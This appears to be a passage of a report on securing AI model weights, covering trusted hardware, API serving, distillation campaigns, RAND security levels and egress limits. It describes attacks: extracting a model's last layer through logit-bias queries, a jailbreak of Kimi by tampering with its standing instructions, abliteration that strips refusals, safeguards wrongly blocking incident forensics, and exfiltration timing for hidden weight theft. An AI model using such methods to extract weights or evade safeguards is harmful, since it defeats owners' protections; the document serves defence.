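- **Key management:** rules for who creates, holds and replaces the keys. In current TEEs, this role falls to the chip's manufacturer by default.

They expect the complete module to be several years away from production. Even a perfect one would leave distillation possible.

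### Phone, customer's site or own data centre

A phone is the hardest of these places to protect. Its owner can take it apart, and nobody will notice. The number of devices makes this worse if all of them carry the same model. Suppose only one user in a million can extract the weights, and each succeeds or fails independently. With ten million phones, the probability that at least one succeeds is

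1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

That user can then publish the decrypted weights. Binding each copy to its device makes copying harder, but the model's secrecy still depends on the least secure phone. Developers should put a model on phones only if they could tolerate its theft, or keep the private part as small as TEESlice does.

A customer's data centre has far fewer machines, and the customer has signed a contract. Gekker and colleagues see confidential computing as a way for owners of closed models to use such sites while keeping control of the weights. A TEE helps against outside hackers and careless employees, but a dishonest customer controls the operating system and can open the server, which is the access that TEE.fail requires. Checking the machine's location doesn't help, because the customer can attack it without moving it. Until sealed modules exist, the model's owner has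 to add protections such as locked cages, cameras and inspections. The equipment costs $1,000, which is trivial next to the value of a frontier model, so the customer's main deterrents are the skill required and the risk of being caught.

The assumptions behind today's TEEs hold best in the owner's own data centre or a large cloud provider's. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites. It also warns that an attacker who got past them might need only 15 minutes with a server. Schneier quotes an estimate of three minutes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Most thieves would come in over the network, though, and a TEE can hide the weights from an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system.

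An intruder may find an easier target than the TEE. An employee who can add programs to the key server's approved list could approve one that exports the weights, and that program would still pass attestation. Owners can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve each change. Another weakness is that owners also keep copies of the weights in places where TEEs are less common. Gekker and colleagues note that most current work on confidential computing covers running finished models, although training produces intermediate copies that represent months of computation. A thief could take an unencrypted copy without attacking the hardware.

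## Why owners serve models through secure APIs, and the objections

A developer who wants to keep a model's weights secret can avoid giving customers a copy, even a locked one. Customers instead query the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that their programs can send over the internet. A secure API also limits who can query the model, how often, for what purpose, and how much the server sends back.

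### What happens to a request

Suppose a law firm's program sends a contract to a model to be summarised, using an encrypted connection and an access key. The server uses the key to identify the customer and check which models it may use and whether it has any quota left. A filter, often a smaller model, checks the text for signs of a forbidden request. If it finds none, the main model runs on the owner's hardware and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The server picks a token and repeats the process until the summary is complete, and a second filter may check the result. The law firm receives the summary and at most a few of the probabilities. The server keeps a record so the owner can bill the firm and look for abuse later.

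A customer who receives the weights file bypasses all these checks. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* therefore recommends serving deployed models through hardened APIs and storing the weights on secure servers rather than local devices.

Shevlane (2022) named the approach and gave an early theory of it in *Structured Access*. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction that prevents users from doing harm with a model and from escaping the controls by modifying or rebuilding it. His main example is GPT-3, for which OpenAI generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned spam, and decided case by case about sensitive uses such as writing social media posts.

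Shevlane mainly argues that a weights file is both information and a tool, and that an API lets people use the tool without getting the information. Withholding part of the information is a poor substitute for an API. Microsoft's researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published the model without the code that produces its text. People couldn't use the chatbot at all without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it without restriction.

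Advocates of serving models through secure APIs argue that nobody can recall released weights, that safeguards work only where the owner runs the model, that a model's answers reveal much less than its weights, and that a few guarded copies are easier to protect than many.

### Nobody can recall a released file

Meta and Mistral could not get their leaked models back, and a developer who publishes a model on purpose cannot get it back either. Shevlane considers this a serious problem because it is hard to predict what a technology will do. A model that seems harmless today may become dangerous when somebody combines it with a later invention. An owner who serves the model through an API can withdraw a single capability, or the whole model, as soon as the danger becomes clear.

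But withdrawing a model achieves little if people can download one that is just as good. Moonshot claims that its open Kimi K3 beats some closed models at certain tasks, so for some purposes people may already be able to. If so, secrecy may delay the spread of a capability by only a few months.

A delay of a few months can still matter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only about 40 companies so they could improve their security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. If Anthropic had published the weights instead, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them. The first premise is therefore true, but how much it matters depends on how far behind the open models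 are and whether anybody uses the time to improve security.

### Safeguards work only where the owner runs the model

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some customers were using its Claude models in ways that could help with biological weapons, and it banned and reported them. CBS News points out that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. When people run a model on their own hardware, the developer has no logs to search or accounts to ban.

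They can also remove the model's refusals. One common method, abliteration, makes a model stop refusing requests of any kind. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models, though many must be variants of the same few.

API users get past safeguards too. Mindgard, a security company, took a week to make Kimi 2.6 produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Its researchers interfered with the standing instructions that govern the model's replies and got it to respond as if it were in a test environment, all without changing any weights. Similar tricks can work on closed models, and a customer who loses an account can open another.

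An API owner who finds a trick in the logs can block it for every user at once. Moonshot can improve its next release, but it can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. Without monitoring, an API owner loses this advantage, and the API still protects the weights but does little to prevent misuse.

### The last layer of a production model

The third premise has looked weaker since 2024, when Carlini, Paleka and colleagues became the first to extract precise information about the weights of commercial language models from ordinary queries (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

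The last layer of a language model turns a list g of h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W · g

W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. The attack works because h is usually a few thousand, while l is in the tens of thousands or more. For example, suppose h = 2 and three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in W. The internal numbers (2, 3) then give the scores (2, 3, 5). The third score is always the sum of the first two, so the lists of three scores vary in only two independent directions. An attacker who collects enough lists can count these directions with a singular value decomposition and learn h, the width of the model. The same calculation also gives W, but with its columns mixed together by an unknown h-by-h table.

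Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (logarithms of probabilities) for the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the score of any token, for instance to discourage a word. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five next to the token R that was already the likeliest. A log-probability y is the score minus a number that is the same for every token, so this number cancels when the attacker subtracts one from another:

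zᵢ − z_R = (yᵢ − y_R) − B

If B is 20 and the API returns −1.2 for token i and −0.5 for R, then the original score of i was 20.7 below that of R. Getting one complete list of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes 25,000 queries, and the attacker needs more than h lists. The queries were cheap, and the researchers found ways to get several lists from the same ones.

For less than $20, researchers recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the cheaper version's last layer would cost under $2,000, but did not try it.

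OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. One defence Carlini and colleagues suggest is to refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Even without probabilities, an attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, and work out the score from the bias needed. Adding noise to the scores also helps, but makes them less useful to customers.

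The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which the researchers tested the method, it contains 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method to the layers below it.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that this limit comes from the answers themselves, not from the techniques used to study them. In a small artificial network, he could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table below the last layer without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal them. He does not prove this for real language models. Even if it were true of them, it would do little to protect an owner, because any set of weights that gives the same answers would be as useful to a thief as the original. Owners are protected because nobody knows how to find such a set for a large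 model without training it.

### Copying through the answers

Distillation is a way of training such a model, at least approximately. The imitator adjusts the weights φ of a model of its own to match the owner's answers to N prompts:

minimise over φ: (1/N) · Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ; φ))

Here f is the owner's model, g is the imitation, and D measures how much their answers to prompt xᵢ differ. If the API returns only text, the imitator trains g to predict that text token by token, as in ordinary language-model training.

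Distillation uses only prompts and answers, so it copies what the imitator asks about. It can transfer a way of solving programming problems or of working in explicit steps. It does not transfer the architecture or the weights, and it mostly misses knowledge that no prompt draws on. The imitator also needs its own base model and the chips to train it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that imitations are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since an imitator has no reason to collect refusals.

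In that February report, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes much larger campaigns. The figures for Alibaba come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), those for Moonshot from The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, and those for DeepSeek's later campaign from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

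| Developer accused | Period or date of report | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | — | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | — | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 | The Free Press Journal |
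| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million | — | Exame |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | The Straits Times |

All these figures come from Anthropic, which attributes the February campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", based on network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. China rejects the accusations, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

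NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) supports them, but its details need some caution. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on output collected from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1.

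If Anthropic's numbers are right, distillation is cheap compared with training. Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, Alibaba would have received 151 billion tokens. At $50 per million, Exame's price for Claude Fable output, they would cost about $7.6 million, a tenth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The real bill may have been lower, since the NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

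### Stopping distillation

Quotas evidently did not stop the imitators. The Alibaba accounts averaged about 43,000 exchanges each, compared with fewer than 700 per account in the February report. An owner can't simply forbid such volumes, because a large customer may need as many for its ordinary software. Imitators can also spread their requests across more accounts. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the imitators' requests with those of other customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

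Owners therefore look for patterns across accounts. According to Exame, the Alibaba accounts all used the same fixed prompt to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which let Anthropic link them. Anthropic also trains classifiers to recognise such requests, shares technical clues with other developers and cloud companies, and more strictly checks the identity of students, security researchers and start-ups. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at the maximum rate.

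The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected imitators, so that those answers are less useful for training. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it. Mei and colleagues note that such defences usually assume an imitator's queries look less like the model's training data than a customer's do. They add that the two kinds of query are hard to tell apart in practice. The agencies report that the Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

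In some of the newer cases, the questions may contain nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on the replies, so the questions came from real users. It also says SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, and an owner cannot block a sale between two other companies.

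Distillation is thus the best objection to the third premise, because an API can leak much of a model's practical value even though it hides nearly all of the weights. But this does not justify releasing the weights. Anyone who has them can also distill the model, with access to every output probability and without quotas or monitoring. An API owner can also deny imitators access to the next model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, presumably because the data it had already collected was losing value.

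### Few copies, but thousands of users

An owner who serves a model through an API only has to guard the servers and backups that hold it, whereas distributed weights are only as safe as the most careless recipient keeps them. But even when there are few copies of the weights, the API can have many users, and any of them may give someone else access to it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. The story relies on an anonymous source and documents that Bloomberg saw. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's earlier practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training. Anthropic told Bloomberg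 that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence beyond how easily the group got in.

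Neither report mentions stolen weights, although the headlines called this a leak. The group could use Mythos only through Anthropic's server. Anthropic could cut off that access, although the group reportedly still had it on 23 April and there is no record of it ending later. If the 40 companies had received the weights instead, a contractor with similar access might have copied the file, and an investigation could not have undone that. The case supports the fourth premise as far as the weights are concerned. It also suggests that the owner of an API may be slow to notice an intruder, since Anthropic's statement reads as if the company had learned of the access from others.

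### What customers lose without the weights

Serving a model through an API protects the owner but reduces customers' security. A hospital that uses an API, for example, has to send its patients' data to another company. The Moonshot affair shows how much such a company can see. Anthropic says that in one conversation that reached its servers, a user it believes belonged to the Chinese military asked about a person tracked across hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. It says it also found working login details for a Russian government database, which had come through DeepSeek. These users thought they were talking to a different company's model and had no way to check. Exame adds that Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

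Customers also depend on the provider, which can withdraw useful capabilities as well as dangerous ones. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, point out that a provider can filter questions, alter answers or replace the model without asking. A clinic that has tested one version of a model may therefore end up using another, whereas it could keep running the tested version if it had the file.

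Researchers who want to know how a model reaches its answers need its internal values, which an ordinary API hides. Shevlane proposes that researchers upload their analysis program to the owner, who runs it on the model and returns the results. This would work for many experiments, but the owner would still decide who may study the model and could refuse a critic.

The case for open weights in cyber-defence rests on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude models to analyse what the agents had left behind, but the safeguards misclassified this as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open models instead. The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but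 argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that openness helps people find and fix flaws. Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to a closed one. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence than either company's statement. An API owner could respond by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, so this helps only those who arranged access beforehand.

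A broader complaint is that APIs concentrate power in a few companies. Shevlane answers that publishing weights lets everyone use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. He adds that many AI tools mainly help people who are already powerful. An employee can't turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss, for example. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules of access. This is a fair reply to people who want public control of AI, but it doesn't help customers who fear losing access, because a regulator can order them cut off as easily as the provider can.

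### OML: distributing the file and selling permission

Cheng and colleagues, some of whom work for the Sentient Foundation, look for a middle way. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download the model and run it locally, but it would need the owner's permission for every question. The user computes a short code h(x) from the question x and sends only the code to the owner. The owner combines it with a secret key k and returns a token:

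p = σ(h(x), k)

The model answers x properly only when it also receives p.

As with key locks, users could bypass a separate check, so the check must be built into the model's calculations in such a way that removing it ruins the model. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, is provably secure but typically requires 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation. Trusted hardware is more practical. Cheng and colleagues dismissed it for large models because they believed suitable graphics chips were not yet available, but that reason no longer holds.

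They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the answers alone are enough to rebuild the model's behaviour. OML therefore can't prevent distillation, and the model's owner would need quotas, as with an API.

Another problem is that if the code h(x) hides the question, the owner can't tell a harmless request from a dangerous one and can only charge for both. A code that reveals the question would let the owner check it, but the user would lose the privacy that was the reason for running the model locally. Either way, the user still depends on the owner to issue tokens.

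The version that Cheng and colleagues actually built, OML 1.0, is much more modest. It doesn't block anything. The owner plants secret questions and answers in the model, as in the watermarks of Adi and colleagues. Companies that offer the model to the public put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then send them the secret questions, and a company that gives the planted answer without reporting the use loses its deposit. If a company hides a share α of its use, n independent tests catch it with probability

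1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A company that hides 10% would have a 99.5% chance of being caught in 50 tests. The researchers planted about 1,000 pairs in a model with seven billion weights with almost no loss of accuracy, and in experiments with up to 2,000 pairs, at least about half survived fine-tuning. If only half of the pairs still work, the chance of being caught in 50 tests is 92%.

This may deter business partners from cheating, but a thief has paid no deposit to lose. Like a watermark, OML 1.0 is also weak against anyone who runs the model in private.

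### Who should use an API

The argument for APIs is strongest for the developer of a closed frontier model whose customers mainly want answers. Such a developer has a lead to protect, capabilities that need monitoring, and enough money for servers and security staff. The argument weakens as open models catch up. An owner whose model is no better than a free one has little to gain from hiding the weights and may lose customers who want to keep their data in-house.

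Some customers can't use an API. A self-driving car must be able to run its model without a connection, and a hospital or an army may not be allowed to send its data outside. These customers need either an open model or a closed one on trusted hardware at their own site, though such hardware still has weaknesses. Running a service is also expensive for small developers. Shevlane suggests a shared host for them, similar to Hugging Face, that would run many developers' models and control access without giving out the files.

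An API limits what users can access, but even for a frontier developer, it does nothing to stop a thief who breaks into the servers behind it.

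## How the layers combine, and where they fail together

An API keeps customers away from the weights, but the owner still has to protect the servers behind it. No single protection is reliable enough, so owners combine several, hoping that one will hold when another fails. Security engineers call this defence in depth.

### Before, during and after a theft

Access control, a small number of copies and trusted hardware act before a theft. Monitoring and egress limits (caps on how much data may leave the servers) act during it. Locks, watermarks and fingerprints act once the thief has the file. The table shows one thief getting past each protection in turn.

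| When it acts | Protection | What has already gone wrong | What the protection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Access control and few copies | Nothing | Keep most outsiders and employees away from the weights |
| Before | Trusted hardware | The thief controls the server | Keep the weights encrypted, unless he can also attack the chip or get his own program approved |
| During | Monitoring | He can read the weights | Reveal him before he has copied them all |
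| During | Egress limit | Nobody has noticed him | Make the copying take months or years |
| After | Key lock | He has the whole file | Make the model useless until he finds the key or retrains it |
| After | Retraining lock | He can run the model | Make it more expensive to adapt |
| After | Watermark or fingerprint | He has adapted the model and sells access to it | Help the owner prove where it came from |

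As long as the egress limit holds, it keeps the weights from being stolen. Once it fails, the owner can only make the stolen copy worth less or try to prove where it came from. The owner has to add locks and watermarks before the theft, even though they only take effect afterward.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Most discussions of how well AI companies protect their weights use a framework from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. The vectors include guessing passwords, exploiting outdated software, tapping cables, bribing employees, planting a spy among job applicants and sending soldiers to take over the building. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets.

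RAND asked experts how likely a single attempt is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. For bribery, the experts put the chance below 20% for amateurs and opportunistic hackers, 60–80% for the most capable criminals and ordinary state operations, and above 80% for a state's top-priority operations. These figures are rough summaries of the experts' opinions, which differed most on the strongest attackers.

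The framework's five security levels describe what it takes to stop increasingly capable attackers:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers required | Typical measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | — | Encryption in storage, a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | — | Weights only on servers, tests by outside experts |
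| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 | A few central copies, which even authorised staff can't read directly |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | A completely isolated network, armed guards |

RAND warns that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security doesn't help against a bribed engineer, and a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights can make every other measure pointless. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on whether the most capable attackers can be stopped. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

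### Where the levels stand in 2026

RAND's detailed plan for SL3, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), lists 262 controls against 31 of the most feasible attack vectors and estimates that a company can introduce them within six to 12 months.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for the highest security level. They belong to a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. The attacker they plan for resembles an organisation of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

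Under the draft, all work on protected models happens on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only software that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. These restrictions may rule out training one model across several sites, which the draft treats as an open question. Another open question is whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

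No current chip meets all the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs still rely on the CPU's protected environment to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers don't promise to stop physical attacks. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The draft is mainly about a developer that uses its best models internally for AI research. Customers can't reach a network with no outside connections, so a developer that also sold access to the same model would need a second copy elsewhere. A thief would presumably target that copy.

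Leading developers appear to be well short of SL5. The Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the claim came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that neither company was fully at SL3.

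Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence, because the company had no commercial reason to make it. According to Gupta, Anthropic's August risk report described its protections as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. RAND's security levels are a guide with no certification process, so a claim that a company is "at SL3" is a judgement.

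### How long a theft takes

An egress limit is the easiest layer to put numbers on. Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who already controls a server and hides the weights in what look like ordinary answers to customers. Let M be the size of the model in bits, k the factor by which he compresses it, and E the number of bits that can leave unnoticed each day. The theft takes

T = M / (k · E) days

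If the owner has a fixed chance p of detecting him each day, he succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

The example is a model of roughly GPT-4's size, served to 100 million daily users. Its 1.8 trillion weights fill 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. If the service sends only text, E is at most 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day, or 0.02% of the text. With p at 0.1%, stealing the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days and succeed 0.25% of the time. Compressing the model 32-fold cuts the time to about 188 days and raises the thief's chance of success to 83%.

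The table applies the same formula to a tighter limit and to services that also send other media:

| What the service sends | Uncompressed: time | Chance of success | Compressed 32-fold: time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text, with a limit ten times tighter | 60,000 days | Practically zero | 1,875 days | 15% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
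| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

A tenfold tighter limit makes the thief run the same daily risk for ten times as many days, which reduces his chance of success to its tenth power. Raising the daily chance of detection from 0.1% to 1% without changing the limit works equally well, and also cuts the thief's chance to 15%. Doing both lowers it to about 1 in 150 million.

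This last figure assumes that detection doesn't depend on how much the thief sends, an assumption Brown and colleagues list among their limitations. If sending a tenth as much also made him a tenth as likely to be noticed each day, a tighter limit would hardly change his chance of success. It would still delay him by years, though, and a five-year-old model may no longer be worth stealing. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and the researchers call their 0.1% "highly situational".

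Compressing the model 32-fold would also damage it, because only half a bit per weight would remain. The most heavily compressed model that the researchers repaired had slightly more than that, and it did not fully recover. At a safer 16-fold compression, the theft takes 375 days and succeeds 69% of the time.

The rows for images, voice and video show why it is useful to generate these media on separate machines, so that the server holding the language model's weights only ever has to send text. Making the weights harder to compress helps much less. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, it became only 3–10% harder to compress. A compressed file that is 10% larger would add about 19 days to the 188.

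### How tight can the limit be?

At SL4, RAND suggests letting no more than about 5% of the weights' size leave per year. For the model above, that is 180 gigabytes. After 32-fold compression, the whole model is 112.5 gigabytes, so a thief who could use the entire allowance could steal it in seven and a half months. RAND anticipated part of this problem and advised owners to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. If the owner applied the 5% limit to the compressed size, the theft would take 20 years.

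Such a limit is hard to apply to a popular service. Brown and colleagues assume that 100 million users receive 3 terabytes of text a day, which would use up the 180 gigabytes in about an hour and a half. The owner could split the service among some 6,000 servers, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, and a service this large may need thousands of servers anyway. But the stricter limit, based on the compressed size, would require almost 200,000. Compressing the answers before sending them would reduce these numbers severalfold, but probably not enough.

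This helps explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so strongly about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views can be right for different systems. A research enclave sends out little besides results, so its limit can be very tight. Thiergart and colleagues state that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

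### Do the layers multiply?

Suppose an owner has three layers of protection and each stops 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, a thief gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single cause defeats all of them, such as a dishonest administrator who holds both the weights and the keys. If c is the probability of this common cause and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the layers' separate chances of failure, the thief succeeds with probability

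c + (1 − c) · q₁q₂q₃ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

The common cause makes the theft about 50 times as likely. Improving the layers hardly helps. If each stopped 99% of attempts instead of 90%, the total chance of theft would fall only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Adding five more layers, to reach the eight that SL5 requires, would have the same effect. Halving the chance of the common cause would reduce the total to 2.6%. The percentages are invented, but an owner in this position should clearly deal with the administrator first.

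Layers can also fail together when the same attackers can defeat all of them. If 90% of attempts came from amateurs, whom every layer stops, and 10% from professionals, whom no layer stops, each layer would stop 90% of attempts when tested alone, but all three together would still stop only 90%.

RAND defines independent layers as ones that should each remain secure even if all the others are completely undermined, and wants testers to attack each one separately. This is a good test, but it doesn't guarantee that failures are statistically independent. Two safes with different combinations pass it because cracking one doesn't open the other, but they can both fail together if the same person knows both combinations.

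Multiplying the layers' failure rates is also valid only if the thief has to get past every layer. If only one of the three layers protects a forgotten backup, he can steal that copy instead and succeed one time in ten.

### Which layers share a weakness

An administrator who manages the servers, keys and logs can defeat access control, encryption and monitoring at once. If the key to a key lock is on the same key server, the lock fails too. The remedy is to divide these powers. RAND recommends requiring at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. For SL4, it also recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles the weights, and logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing. The delay gives colleagues time to notice if an intruder uses two stolen accounts to approve his own change overnight.

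Trusted hardware and a key lock whose key sits in the same chip both depend on the chip's manufacturer. If an attacker can forge the chip's attestation, a key server that accepts it may send him the keys to both. Thiergart and colleagues address a similar risk on connections between sites by requiring two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. This is harder to do with the processors that run the model, because whichever one does the calculation must hold the decrypted weights.

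A thief who steals the unlocked copy the owner keeps for developing the next version avoids both kinds of lock, as well as any watermark the owner adds only to customers' copies. A fingerprint still works, because the unlocked copy has it too.

**Further training.** A thief who compresses the weights has to repair them with more training, and the same training may undo a key lock and wear down a watermark. These protections therefore don't count as separate layers against a thief with plenty of computing power. In tests, however, fingerprints in the weights survived even very long further training.

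**Distillation** avoids almost every defense in the first table because the imitator never uses the weights. Only query limits, monitoring, and watermarks designed to carry over into imitations can hinder it.

An egress limit shares fewer weaknesses with the other layers if separate hardware enforces it. It doesn't depend on a secret key, and an intruder who takes over the server's software can't change it. It also works when nobody notices the intruder, which is why Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the last barrier. The limit doesn't cover their encrypted disks, which can carry the whole model out of the building, so whoever approves such a transfer shouldn't also hold the key to the disk.

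### One company with two models

Suppose a company with 200 employees serves a model with 70 billion weights to a million people a day through an API, and puts a version with 1 billion weights on its customers' phones. The two models need different protection.

For the large model, the company should start by finding every copy, including backups and versions saved during training, and deleting those it doesn't need. This takes some staff time and will annoy researchers who like to keep their own copies. RAND recommends encrypting the remaining copies and restricting access by role. RAND's SL3 allows up to 20 people to copy the weights, but a company this small should manage with three or four, and require two of them to approve each copy.

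The company should then run the model on GPUs in protected mode, which hides the weights from an intruder who takes over the operating system. If the company spends $10 million a year on GPUs and protected mode reduces their output by 5%, the lost output costs about $500,000 a year. Different people should manage the key server and the model servers, or the protection will depend on one administrator.

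An egress limit is inexpensive and slows theft considerably. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second can send the 140-gigabyte model in less than two minutes. If each customer receives as much text as in the example above, the service needs to send only 30 gigabytes a day. A limit at that level would stretch the theft to almost five days, or three and a half hours with 32-fold compression. That is still too fast, so the company must also check that outgoing data look like normal answers. If stolen data can then use only 0.02% of the daily limit without being noticed, the compressed theft takes two years. In practice the limit has to be somewhat higher, because customers don't spread their questions evenly over the day.

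A forensic watermark costs almost nothing and can show which server a leak came from. The company should also keep dated training records in case it needs a fingerprint. A key lock would add little to the encryption, because the key would have to be on the same servers. A retraining lock isn't worth the lost performance, since the published method lowered an 8-billion-weight model's score on a standard exam by 15 points.

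Security staff are likely to cost more than any of this technology. RAND's SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, which is 12% of this company's staff. A company of this size will probably rely on a cloud provider's guards and tools, meet SL2 in full, and add the parts of SL3 that protect the weights most directly.

Egress limits and monitoring don't work for the small model, because the company doesn't control the phones it runs on. The company should therefore only ship a model that it could accept being published. Encryption tied to each phone's secure chip is still worthwhile, because it stops ordinary users from copying the file. To keep costs low, the company can send everyone the same encrypted model and encrypt only the short key separately for each phone. A watermark or fingerprint would help if a rival put the model in its own app.

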